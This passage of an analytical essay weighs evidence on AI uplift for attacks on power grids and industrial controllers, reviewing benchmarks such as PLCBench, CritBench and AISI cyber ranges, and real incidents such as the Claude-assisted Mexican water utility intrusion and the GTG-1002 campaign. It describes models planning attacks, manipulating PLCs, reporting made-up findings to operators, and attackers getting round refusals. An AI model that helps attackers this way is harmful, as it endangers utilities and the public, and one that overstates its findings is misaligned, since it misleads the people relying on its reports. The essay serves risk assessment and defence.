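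Of the study's 16,980 tests, 13,884 covered only single decisions, 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan and 576 were runs in a simulator, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. If Frenos divided the plan attempts evenly, each model made about 252.

Three of the frontier models succeeded in 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% of their attempts. Each made about 252 attempts, so the differences among these three could easily be due to chance. The other three frontier models succeeded in 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% of their attempts. The best foreign open-weight model reached 36.2% and the best American one 5.2%.

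Frenos told the models about the target, the attacker's existing access, the available actions and the goal. The models had to arrange the actions into a sequence that would reach the goal. A plan counted as viable if it would have worked in Frenos's simulation. However, Frenos reported only 576 simulated runs for 2,520 plans. Unless one run could check several plans, Frenos must have scored most of them some other way.

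A real attacker lacks much of the information that the models in this study were given. The models started with the kind of knowledge that the Ukrainian attackers had only after six months of reconnaissance. A list of available actions also makes the task easier, because the model doesn't have to think of an approach. The study therefore tests the planning that an intruder does after getting in, but not how well a model would choose a target from public sources.

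The large gap between models may come from fairly small differences in how reliably they make each decision. If a plan needs five correct decisions in a row, a model that gets each one right 98% of the time will produce a valid plan in 90% of attempts, but a model that is right 80% of the time will do so in 33%. If this explains the gap, a modest improvement in a weaker model could raise its score a lot.

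Refusals are another possible explanation, though it is unclear from news coverage whether the study counted a refusal as a failed plan. If it did, a model that refused two-thirds of the requests and otherwise planned as well as the leaders would score about 30%, roughly what the best of the three weaker frontier models scored. Yeni Şafak links the gap between commercial and open-weight models to differences in safeguards. That seems backwards, since weaker safeguards should lead to fewer refusals and higher scores.

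When plans failed, the models had sometimes skipped a necessary step or assumed privileges that the attacker did not have. Key4biz points out that a competent person could catch such errors. A group without engineers may not have such a person.

Frenos also distinguishes coverage (the share of attack paths where a model succeeded at least once) from consistency (the share of all attempts that succeeded). If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 32% of the time would find at least one valid plan in five attempts about 85% of the time. But the attacker would have no simulator to check which of the five plans were valid.

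Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, said that the researchers had used a relatively simple setup and that better software around the models might have improved the scores (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*). That is plausible, but Frenos didn't test it. Frenos has a commercial interest in the result because it sells simulated attacks on "digital twins", software copies of a customer's industrial network (IT Brief Australia). That interest isn't a reason to dismiss the scores, but outsiders can't repeat the tests without knowing which models Frenos used.

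### Choosing targets on a small test grid

A plan to disrupt a grid also depends on how electricity flows between sites. *LLM-Guided Cyber-Physical Attack Path Identification in Smart Grids* (Elshazly, Roberts and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether models can work out which parts of a network matter most. The researchers, from Tennessee Tech and the Lebanese American University, had funding from the US National Science Foundation. They added an invented communication network of routers to a standard test grid with 14 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect.

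The researchers tested three small open-weight models (versions of LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen), all far less capable than frontier models. They gave each model a full description of how the buses and routers were connected, then asked it to rank the most critical ones and propose routes from a router to an important bus. They compared its answers with simulations of cascading failures, which the model had not seen, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

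When the models had only the network description, about a third of the routers they ranked in the top three belonged there. The share rose to between 66% and 100% when the models first wrote structured threat reports using MITRE's catalogue of attacker behaviour and a common method of classifying threats. For buses, two of the models reached about 85% agreement on the top seven, though picking seven of the 14 buses at random would get half of them right on average.

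The models did worse on complete routes, with at best 48% of a model's routes exactly matching the reference routes. The references came from a formula that combined the simulated damage with risk scores from threat reports like those the models had used. A match therefore shows that a route fits the researchers' method, but not that it would work.

The damage scores have a similar problem. They combine the share of demand that the grid fails to supply with losses of "network efficiency", which usually measures how well connected the points in a network are. Hines and colleagues found that lost connections were a poor guide to the size of a blackout. A model that ranks buses from a connection diagram could therefore score well partly by finding buses whose loss reduces connectivity, whether or not it causes a large blackout.

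The comparison with ordinary tools is a better measure of uplift than the models' accuracy. The models took 40 to 90 seconds per route, while the reference method took almost six minutes, including about three minutes for the cascade simulation. Elshazly and colleagues present this as a large time saving, and it might be for a utility that repeats the analysis often. But an attacker planning for months gains nothing from saving five minutes. The simulation also supplied the correct answers, so anyone able to run it would do better without the model.

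The test didn't cover whether a model could still help someone who can't run the simulation, or help them learn to run it. It also gave the models a complete and correct diagram. A real regional grid has thousands of buses, and Elshazly and colleagues leave larger networks to future work.

### Tasks in an emulated substation

In a digital substation, protective relays and other devices exchange measurements and commands over a computer network. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) uses 81 tasks to test whether agents can work with such equipment. The researchers, all at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, say they want to measure abilities that tests of ordinary IT miss.

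Thirty tasks involve reading the files that describe a substation's configuration, such as counting its protective functions or finding an unauthorised change. Another 30 involve recorded network traffic. In the remaining 21, the agent works on a live, emulated device and may have to change its state, such as by opening a circuit breaker. The evaluation software checks the device directly on these tasks, so reporting success isn't enough to pass.

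OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 86.4% overall, averaged over three runs. The best open-weight model, Qwen3.5, scored 76.6%, and the small GPT-5 nano scored 43.3%. GPT-5.1 had a median cost of three cents and a median time of 25 seconds per task.

The models did better at reading about a substation than at operating one. They could use the vocabulary of the relevant standard, but on live devices they often tried to change read-only values or failed to keep track of what they had already done. Some got stuck in loops when a tool returned unfamiliar output.

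Keppler and colleagues also gave the agents specialised software tools that turn complicated industrial communication into simple functions. These made a large difference on the live tasks:

| Model | Live tasks without specialised tools | Live tasks with them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25.5% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% |

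Both open-weight models did better with the tools than GPT-5.1 did without them, so good tools can matter more than a better model on this kind of task. An attacker who lacks engineers may struggle to obtain or build such tools, so the scores without tools are probably the better guide to what GPT-5.1 could do for that attacker. The scores with tools are more relevant to an attacker who already has experts, but those experts could presumably do many of the tasks themselves.

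This gap may not last, because GPT-5.1 is an older model and agents have since become much better at writing and repairing their own tools. The tests also used emulated devices with standard software. Keppler and colleagues caution that such tests can't replace research on the manufacturers' own software in real relays, and they plan to add physical equipment.

Causing a blackout takes much more than opening an emulated breaker, and none of the 81 tasks measured whether customers would have lost power.

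### From network access to a physical effect

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and controls equipment. A hacker who changes a value in a PLC may achieve nothing, because the controller may overwrite the change or the physical process may correct itself. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent that can reach a PLC over a network can turn that access into a lasting physical effect.

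The researchers connected four real commercial programmable logic controllers (PLCs) to simulations of four processes: a single tank, a heating process, a combined mixing and evaporation process, and four linked tanks. The simulated plants could not break. Each agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process, a harmful objective, limited readings from the process, programming tools, and public software for communicating with industrial devices. The agent was not told how the controller communicated, what program it was running, or which stored values affected the process.

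Five models attempted each of the 16 combinations of controller and process three times, making 240 runs. An agent had at most 100 actions and one hour per run. The researchers scored each run from independent records of the network, the controller and the simulated process.

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the controller's communication service | 191 | 80% |
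| Reading valid data | 142 | 59% |
| Changing any value | 141 | 59% |
| Changing a value linked to the process | 137 | 57% |
| Keeping the process in a warning state for 5 seconds | 115 | 48% |
| Sustaining the full objective for 30 seconds | 75 | 31% |

Most failures occurred at two points. In 98 runs, the agent never obtained a valid reading from the controller, and 96 of those runs involved two of the four controllers. In another 62 runs, the agent changed a relevant value but couldn't sustain the objective, usually because the process and its automatic controls counteracted the change. Only five runs failed between these points, so once an agent could read from a controller, it could nearly always change a relevant value.

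The two obstacles were about equally important. If every agent had been able to read from its controller and the later success rates had stayed the same, about 53% of runs would have succeeded. If every agent that changed a relevant value had then sustained the objective, 57% would have succeeded. In a separate experiment, agents used a simulated controller with a common, easier interface. All 60 runs got past the first obstacle but only half achieved the objective, which supports the first estimate.

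In 90 matched runs, giving agents more detailed readings of the process raised their success rate after a relevant change from 44.2% to 64.0%. Utilities need these readings too, so Zhou and colleagues recommend that access to detailed monitoring not automatically include permission to change settings.

The average success rate was 31%, but it varied widely between models. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs (79%), while the other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192 (19%). Gemini 3.5 Flash had 15 successes, Kimi K2.7 nine, Sonnet 5 eight and DeepSeek V4 Pro five. Refusals counted as failures, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean low ability. GPT 5.5 succeeded at least once on all 16 combinations, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only nine of them.

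PLCBench comes closer than the other tests to showing who would gain from a model. Before the main experiment, the researchers used a script to confirm that the objective was achievable on every combination. Anyone who knows the controller and the process well enough to write such a script doesn't need a model. Someone with network access but no relevant knowledge would probably fail almost every time without help, so the uplift from GPT 5.5 could be close to 79 percentage points. The uplift for a control engineer who doesn't know the particular site would be somewhere between these two. The researchers didn't give the tasks to such an engineer, although doing so would have cost little and been very useful.

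Zhou and colleagues conclude that capable agents can now work out some of the site knowledge that attackers previously had to gather in advance. This is evidence that a model can be useful even without private details. But the simulated plants were small, and the agents already had an accurate description of the process and a clearly defined objective. A large substation or power plant has many more values to understand, and its operators might notice someone experimenting with those values.

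Thirty seconds is also a short time. The experiment did not include equipment damage, plant-wide effects or operators who could intervene. The average run lasted about half an hour, so an operator who noticed the first suspicious requests would often have had time to disconnect the controller.

### Longer operations

A real attack would combine many tasks of this kind. AISI tests longer operations on cyber ranges, which are isolated, simulated networks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges. One requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and the other requires a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

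The models did better when AISI let them use more computing power during an attempt. Each time AISI multiplied the computing budget by a given factor, performance rose by about the same amount, and AISI saw no plateau. Someone with money can therefore get more out of an existing model, although each improvement costs more than the last.

No model had completed the industrial range, called Cooling Tower, by April 2026. In May, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. With only ten attempts, the success rate is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%.

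AISI has since tested later models on a harder range, but this one simulates a research company's office network and has no industrial equipment. Help Net Security reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research part of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had not planted a route for the models to find. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

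In those runs the models built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. If they can do the same with industrial equipment, the large gap in CritBench between agents with and without specialised tools should shrink. This inference comes from an IT test and may not hold for industrial devices, which give less helpful feedback when something goes wrong.

The conditions on this range favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, and the network had automatic protection but no staff investigating alerts. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A setup mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the result a significant step up but said it doesn't prove that a model could evade a capable security team.

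In October 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen reported that frontier models had achieved all eight attack objectives it set in an isolated laboratory in Virginia. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes the laboratory as a stand-in for a manufacturing plant, with hundreds of IT and OT devices, real controllers, sensors and a robotic arm. The models received only the boundaries of the network, with no engineering documents or guidance about OT, so this was a stricter test of their ability to find information for themselves than the Frenos study.

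Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that in one run a model went from a breach of the outer network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, a model took control of a robotic arm and moved it. The models also adapted when something blocked them. However, security software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, one controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in one run a local setting prevented a motor from starting remotely.

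Booz Allen required the models to wait for a person's approval before any physical action, so the tests weren't fully autonomous. Help Net Security doesn't give the number of attempts per objective, so eight out of eight could mean that the models nearly always succeeded or that they succeeded at least once on each objective. GPT 5.5 achieved 16 out of 16 in PLCBench by the second standard, even though a fifth of its runs failed.

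A skilled engineer could have done most of what the models did in the laboratory. The models' advantage was speed, because one run combined work that would usually take several specialists days. If that estimate is right, the models would save an expert team a lot of labour and might let a team without those specialists attempt the work. Booz Allen didn't run a human team through the same objectives, so the size of the saving is uncertain. It also sells cybersecurity services and benefits if clients take the threat seriously.

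An earlier Booz Allen test suggests that success in a purpose-built environment may not carry over to real systems. The firm asked models to find flaws in software, and all of them scored close to the maximum on flaws the researchers had planted. But nine frontier models scored zero on a genuine flaw in a large software library, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. The zero is doubtful, because Booz Allen's report also credits Anthropic's models with spotting the flaw. The gap between planted and genuine flaws was still large, though, and a laboratory plant may likewise be easier to attack than a real one that has grown untidily over decades.

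Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, used Claude to emulate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, aiming to find weaknesses before an attacker does. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that the work took far less time than it would have without Claude. Anthropic makes Claude and has an interest in showing that it helps defenders. Attackers could save time in the same way, but only if they already had something like PNNL's expertise and a good simulation of their target.

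In a test environment, the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt a known attack on one industrial controller so that it worked on another device. Cybersecurity Dive reported in September 2026 that Forescout's researchers thought this could lower the barrier for attackers, though significant hurdles remained before a model could do it without human guidance.

This matters especially for attacks on many plants, which might need a different version of the malware for each one. If a model greatly reduces the work of making each new version, a small team could attempt more targets. However, Forescout's experts guided the model and moved the attack to one other device, so the study can't show how the effort would grow across a real grid.

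### How far the results apply to a grid attack

In the hypothetical four-stage attack, the model helped only with planning, and the chance of success rose from 0.0003 to 0.0009. The industrial tests suggest that a capable agent could help with the later stages too. Suppose it also raised the chance of understanding the site from 0.2 to 0.5 and the chance of causing and sustaining the effect from 0.1 to 0.3:

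0.9 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.00675

The attacker would now succeed about once in 148 attempts, 22.5 times as often as without the model. These numbers are invented, but they show why moderate help at several stages can matter more than excellent help at one. The chance of gaining access would still limit the overall success rate to 5%.

Most of the tests assume that the attacker already has some access. Frenos gave its models initial access, PLCBench started each agent with a reachable controller, and Booz Allen's timed run began with a breach of the outer network. AISI's results on office networks are the best evidence that models could help an attacker get from IT into OT, but that agent also started with a connection to the network. A utility that keeps its controllers unreachable from outside would prevent many of these attacks, however well the model scores on PLCBench.

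The tests had no active defenders, which probably makes the models look more dangerous than they are, though it's hard to tell by how much. GPT 5.5's successful runs in PLCBench took a median of 38 actions. If each action had a 2% chance of alerting someone, a run of that length would go unnoticed 46% of the time. With a 5% chance, it would go unnoticed only 14% of the time. But an alert is useful only if someone acts on it quickly, and the Booz Allen run took 16 minutes, less time than many utilities would need to decide whether an alarm is real.

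Defenders can use models too, as PNNL did. A fair test would put agents on both sides and give the defender the advantages a utility has, such as knowing its own network and being able to disconnect parts of it, but none of these tests did.

These tests almost entirely omit the physics of a whole grid. The controllers in PLCBench ran tanks and heaters, Booz Allen simulated a factory, and PNNL simulated a waterworks. CritBench used substation equipment without a surrounding grid, and Elshazly and colleagues simulated a grid with only 14 buses. No agent had to find a combination of failures that would start a cascade and then prevent operators from restoring supply. Nor did any have to coordinate an operation across many sites, which GovAI considers the main constraint on a very large attack. Success against one controller is therefore more relevant to a local outage than to a regional one.

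No people took part in these tests for comparison, and how much that matters depends on the attacker. A state's specialists would mainly work faster. For a group that has gained access but has no control engineers, PLCBench and the Booz Allen tests suggest that a frontier agent could supply skills the group would otherwise have to hire. These results are still stronger evidence of uplift than the 2025 human trials on IT tasks, because the agents completed work that a novice almost certainly couldn't.

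The *International AI Safety Report* judged in February 2026 that AI systems couldn't yet carry out cyberattacks autonomously. On test ranges, that judgement was out of date within months. A model completed Cooling Tower in May, and by December the newest models could work through a hardened office network for many hours without help. The tests don't settle whether the judgement still holds for a real utility with staff watching its network, because no one has let an agent attempt the whole operation against people trying to stop it.

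## Real attacks in which language models were used

Some intruders now use language models in real attacks, where defenders try to stop them. No model helped anyone cut off electricity in the cases below. The closest case is an intrusion at a Mexican water utility, where the attacker's model singled out a system connected to industrial equipment and tried to break into it.

### The Mexican water utility

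According to Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, an unknown attacker broke into 11 Mexican government organisations and a municipal water and drainage utility between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker stole large amounts of government data and civilian records. In late February, researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the campaign. They brought in Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, to examine the intrusion at the utility.

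Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 artefacts, mostly AI-written malicious scripts. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write, test and repair the tools, and used OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data and organise it into reports in Spanish.

Claude wrote the attacker's main program, which had 17,000 lines and 49 modules built on publicly known techniques, and kept revising it during the intrusion as parts failed. A separate program for controlling compromised machines went from a basic version to a professional one within two days.

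The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that carries data between the office network and the industrial equipment. The attacker hadn't told it anything about industrial systems, but Claude identified the server as a possible route to the utility's operations and rated it a valuable target. It then read the manufacturer's documentation and ran a large automated attempt to guess the password. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had reached the industrial network.

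In the four-stage example, this attacker would have failed at gaining access. With a correct password, the attacker would still have had to understand how the utility's pumps and drains worked and what would disrupt them. The intrusion doesn't show whether Claude could have helped with that.

Dragos concluded that the models helped put known methods to use much faster but contributed no new industrial technique. It estimates that they cut tool development from days or weeks to hours. WaterISAC, the American water sector's information-sharing body, similarly says in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* that such attacks are not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated, but that AI makes common weaknesses quicker to exploit.

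### The same attacker without a model

The attacker could probably have carried out most of the campaign without a model, but more slowly. The techniques were public, and criminals were stealing government databases long before language models existed. A slower attacker might have attacked four or five organisations in the same three months instead of twelve, though that is a guess.

Dragos reports that the attacker behind the attempt on the industrial server had no earlier aim of targeting operational technology (OT) and showed no meaningful knowledge of it. Without Claude, the attacker might have copied the utility's records and left. If so, Claude's main contribution was to help choose the target after the attacker was already inside.

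Dragos worries about this because many more intruders understand IT than OT. Suppose 1,000 intruders a year get into utilities' office networks. If 10 of them go on to target the industrial equipment and 2% of those succeed, there will be one success every five years. If models led 200 of them to try, at the same success rate, there would be four successes a year, a twentyfold increase.

These numbers are invented and probably too pessimistic. The newcomers would succeed less often than people who had deliberately chosen to attack OT, and most data thieves have no reason to damage a waterworks. Still, the risk models described earlier would need to include these intruders, who would not previously have counted as attackers on industrial systems.

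The best evidence of what the attacker would have done without a model would be their earlier operations without one. Dragos found no overlap between the attacker and any group it tracks, so there is no such record. The next best evidence would be comparable intrusions by people who did not use AI, if investigators recorded how long those intruders took to notice industrial systems and how often they tried to reach them.

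Attackers' conversations with a model can also indicate whether they already knew how to do the work. They probably did if they often corrected the model, and probably didn't if they asked what a server was for. The finding that Claude identified the industrial server without being asked is this kind of evidence, and it is more convincing than an inference from the speed of the attack.

Researchers could also recreate the situation by giving people with ordinary hacking skills access to a copy of a utility's office network, letting half of them use a model, and recording who recognised the industrial server. If 20% recognised it without a model and 60% with one, the trial would need about 22 people per group. That is far fewer than most uplift trials need, because the expected difference is large.

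When a developer bans an attacker's account, the ban can serve as a rough test of whether the model was helping. A sharp drop in the attacker's pace would suggest that it was. If the pace didn't drop, the model might still have helped, because the attacker could have switched to another one.

### AI-generated scripts for industrial controllers

On 19 August 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy (DOE) and the EPA warned in *Defending an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs). The agencies say attackers use AI to write the scripts from public information about the controllers and to revise them quickly. The scripts pose as ordinary monitoring tools, and some can change values in a controller as well as read them.

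The agencies do not attribute the attacks to a group or country, name a victim, or report an outage. They list energy among the six most targeted sectors, but don't disclose how many energy sites the attackers reached or what happened there. They assess that the likely purpose is persistent reconnaissance, to develop the attackers' abilities and prepare for later disruption. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, also describes mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

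The advisory's boldest claim is that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working attack scripts. The agencies give no figures to support this and don't explain how they know AI wrote the scripts, though they may have good evidence that they can't publish. The claim is plausible, since in PLCBench a model that could reach a controller often used that access to cause a physical effect.

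The attackers in the advisory rely on known flaws, weak passwords and public software, which is also compatible with Dragos' view that models add no new industrial capability. But old techniques can still do harm if more people can use them.

The agencies describe attackers who search for controllers that are exposed to the internet or poorly separated from other networks. These attackers target whichever sites they find, which are unlikely to be the few whose loss would strain a grid. Such a campaign could cause many scattered failures at small plants. To cause a large outage, the attackers would also have to know which sites matter and find those sites exposed. Accordingly, the advisory first recommends basic steps for operators: identifying the controllers they own, updating them, and keeping them off the internet.

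### How a state's hackers divided the work

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a well-resourced group using a language model for spying. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

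Human operators chose the targets. Claude, running as a group of agents, then surveyed the networks, looked for flaws, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data. The operators approved important decisions, such as whether to move from reconnaissance to a break-in, whether to use stolen passwords to go further into a network, and what to take. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

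In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. At the midpoints of these ranges, the operator accounts for about 4% of the time in the first example and 5% in the second. Anthropic attributes more of the total effort, 10% to 20%, to human operators, perhaps because they also had to start each campaign and check the results.

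If people really did a tenth to a fifth of the work, the same staff could run at most five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller because the operators had to check Claude's output, which often overstated findings and sometimes included made-up ones, such as passwords that didn't work. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it was describing models from 2025, and later ones have completed much longer operations on test ranges.

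This case resembles the earlier example of a skilled team that is short of time. The operators chose the target and purpose and left the execution to the model. The model therefore saved labour on the most labour-intensive part of the attack, and apparently contributed little to the initial planning. In Mexico, by contrast, an attacker with less knowledge got a new target from the model. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they fit the expectation that models help experts do more and help others attempt things they would not have tried.

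*Anthropic's AI Attack Story* criticises the account for its lack of technical evidence. It points out that security firms usually publish the traces an attacker leaves, such as internet addresses and the digital fingerprints of malicious files, so that other organisations can search for them, but Anthropic published none. The criticism is fair, because without them outsiders cannot match GTG-1002 to a group they already know or find victims that Anthropic missed.

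Those traces would not have settled the most striking claim, the 80% to 90% figure, because it comes from records of how the attackers used Claude, which only Anthropic holds. An independent researcher would need to see a sample of those records to check it. Even if the figure is correct, the share of the work done by a model does not measure uplift, because a state with enough staff could have done the same work by hand.

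Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) partly answers the criticism. It names the malware used by a Russian espionage group, includes a section for technical traces, and links some of the group's activity to a method Microsoft had reported separately. Anthropic also finds that criminals and lone individuals have since adopted GTG-1002's methods.

In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals who had broken into an energy company claimed that they could remotely control the current drawn by electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic reports this only as the criminals' claim and doesn't mention any effect on the grid. If each charger draws 7 kilowatts, 600,000 would have to be charging at the same moment to equal the 4,200 megawatts that Germany lost near Cologne without a general outage.

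### Damaging attacks with no known link to AI

The public record does not connect language models to the attacks that did the most physical harm in 2026. One of these attacks shut down a British power plant for four days in July. Newspapers blamed hackers linked to Iran, but *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (Stan, 2026) notes that the British government has not formally attributed the attack. ITPro's *Iranian cyber attack on UK power plant ‘should concern every organization’* describes the site as a small gas generator.

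Energy minister Michael Shanks called the generator "tiny" and said that nobody lost power, according to Envirotec's *Iran-linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days* (2026). These attackers stopped a generator, which none of the AI-assisted intruders above is known to have done. James Griffiths, a former adviser to the British intelligence agency GCHQ, said in Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) that nothing had been released about how the attack happened.

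In the same month, attackers targeted American water systems. Khaleej Times' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked* (2026) counts at least 30 incidents in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July. ITPro reports that the campaign affected more than a dozen states, that several water companies could no longer monitor their equipment, and that some of the equipment shut down. The attackers changed settings on controllers that anyone could reach over the internet, which takes little skill.

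*Federal Agencies Update Warning on Iranian Cyber Actors Targeting PLCs* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Iran-affiliated hackers had already disrupted industrial controllers in several American sectors, causing financial losses. IOActive's *Iranian-Affiliated Actors Expand PLC Targeting to Siemens and Schneider Electric* (2026), citing the official warning, says the intruders disabled safety shutdowns and alarms at one site. This was a more dangerous result than any in the Mexican case.

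The August advisory appeared a few weeks after the water incidents and concerns similar equipment, but the agencies don't connect the two. They describe unidentified attackers with AI-generated scripts, and they don't attribute the July disruptions to those scripts. The same people could be behind both, but reports that treat the two as connected blame AI for damage that nobody has publicly traced to it.

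None of the physical attacks on substations and power lines described earlier has a confirmed link to a chatbot either. A saboteur who asked a chatbot for advice might leave a record on a phone or with the chatbot's developer, so confirmation would probably come from a criminal case, perhaps years after the attack.

### What incident reports can establish

Investigators have three main ways to find out that an attacker used a model. The model's developer can see the conversations on its own service. Researchers sometimes recover the attacker's files, as Gambit Security did. Otherwise, investigators have to infer that a model was used from the code left on the victim's network, which is much less reliable because people and models often write similar code.

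The files recovered from Mexico were unusually useful because they showed how the attacker combined models from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company would normally see only the activity on its own models, and neither would have seen anything if the attacker had used an open-weight model instead.

The absence of a public link to AI is therefore weak evidence that an attacker didn't use it. Suppose attackers use a model in half of all damaging attacks, and investigators discover and publish this in a fifth of those cases. Each attack then has a 10% chance of being publicly linked to AI, and there is a 73% chance that none of three independent attacks would be.

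Evidence that an attacker used a model will also become less informative. Attackers are programmers, and programmers now use models for routine work. If nearly all attackers eventually use a model for something, we will learn almost nothing about uplift from knowing that a particular attacker did.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) has the best available data on how attackers use models. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these accounts, 67% used Claude to develop malware. Only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, which an intruder usually has to do to get from IT into OT.

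Of the 13,873 actions that Guru and colleagues recorded, only 2.8% were meant to disrupt or damage a victim's systems or to destroy data. So most of these attackers used the model for preparation, mainly to write software rather than to choose targets or work out what effect to cause.

In Anthropic's report of September 2026, by contrast, models directly carried out or coordinated most of the operations. The difference probably comes mainly from how the cases were selected. Anthropic states that its report covers its most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. The 832 accounts are a broader sample, but Guru and colleagues chose them because the records contained enough detail to classify. Neither source can show how common AI use is among attackers in general, since nobody knows how many attackers there are or how many escaped detection.

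Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. They state that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from about 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

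Accounts that used Claude to move through networks reportedly had higher scores, averaging 56.4 compared with 46.8 overall. But the scoring gave this activity a high weight, so these accounts were likely to score higher from the start.

Anthropic assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth. Its records are good evidence of an attacker's speed and scale with a model, since an investigator can count requests per second or victims. An analyst has to judge how this compares with what the same attacker could have done without AI.

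The organisations that publish incident reports have an interest in how readers understand them. Dragos, for example, sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it benefits if readers accept its conclusion that prevention alone is becoming inadequate. On its download page, Dragos advertises the Mexican case as the first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment, but its blog post describes only a failed attempt on a system next to OT. In that post, Dragos also warns against hype and reports that it doesn't see autonomous AI disrupting infrastructure in real attacks, which suggests that it isn't only trying to frighten customers.

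Anthropic has mixed incentives to report misuse. Revealing that criminals and spies used its product is embarrassing, but it also advertises how capable the product is and how well the company polices it. Anthropic also argues that defenders need the abilities that attackers misuse, which supports its decision to keep releasing models. Government agencies want utilities to fix exposed controllers quickly, and an urgent warning about AI may get more attention than another reminder about passwords.

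Some organizations that publish information about attacks have reasons to play them down. SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* suggests that the British authorities wanted to keep the July attack as quiet as possible. The public learned of it only in late August, from the Telegraph, and most other newspapers relied on that account. Until someone publishes how the hackers got in and what they did there, outsiders cannot tell whether they used a language model.

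## Why refusals are a weak safeguard

The attacker in Mexico got weeks of help from commercial models trained to refuse harmful requests. Refusals are the safeguard users notice most, but they protect little on their own because they depend mainly on how someone words a request, while the harm depends on who is asking and what they do with all the answers.

### What a refusal acts on

Developers usually teach refusals by training a model on examples of good responses, then rewarding responses that people or another AI system rate as safer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that this training changes the model's surface behaviour but not its underlying abilities. Determined users can evade refusals and use those abilities.

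A model usually has no reliable way to find out who wrote a request or why. Many questions about the grid are useful to defenders and attackers alike:

| Question | Why an engineer or regulator might ask | Why an attacker might ask |
|---|---|---|
| How much reserve capacity does a grid need? | To set or check a reliability standard | To guess whether one failure would matter |
| Why do large transformers take so long to replace? | To decide how many spares to buy | To estimate how long an outage could last |
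| How do operators restore power after a blackout? | To train control-room staff | To judge whether an attack is worth the effort |

Students ask all three questions as well, and the wording could be identical every time.

Hacking requests can also be ambiguous. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone repairing software or someone preparing to break into it. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* reports that after the Mexican intrusion, OpenAI called the analysis its model had done for the attacker "inherently dual use", since security teams do the same analysis after a break-in.

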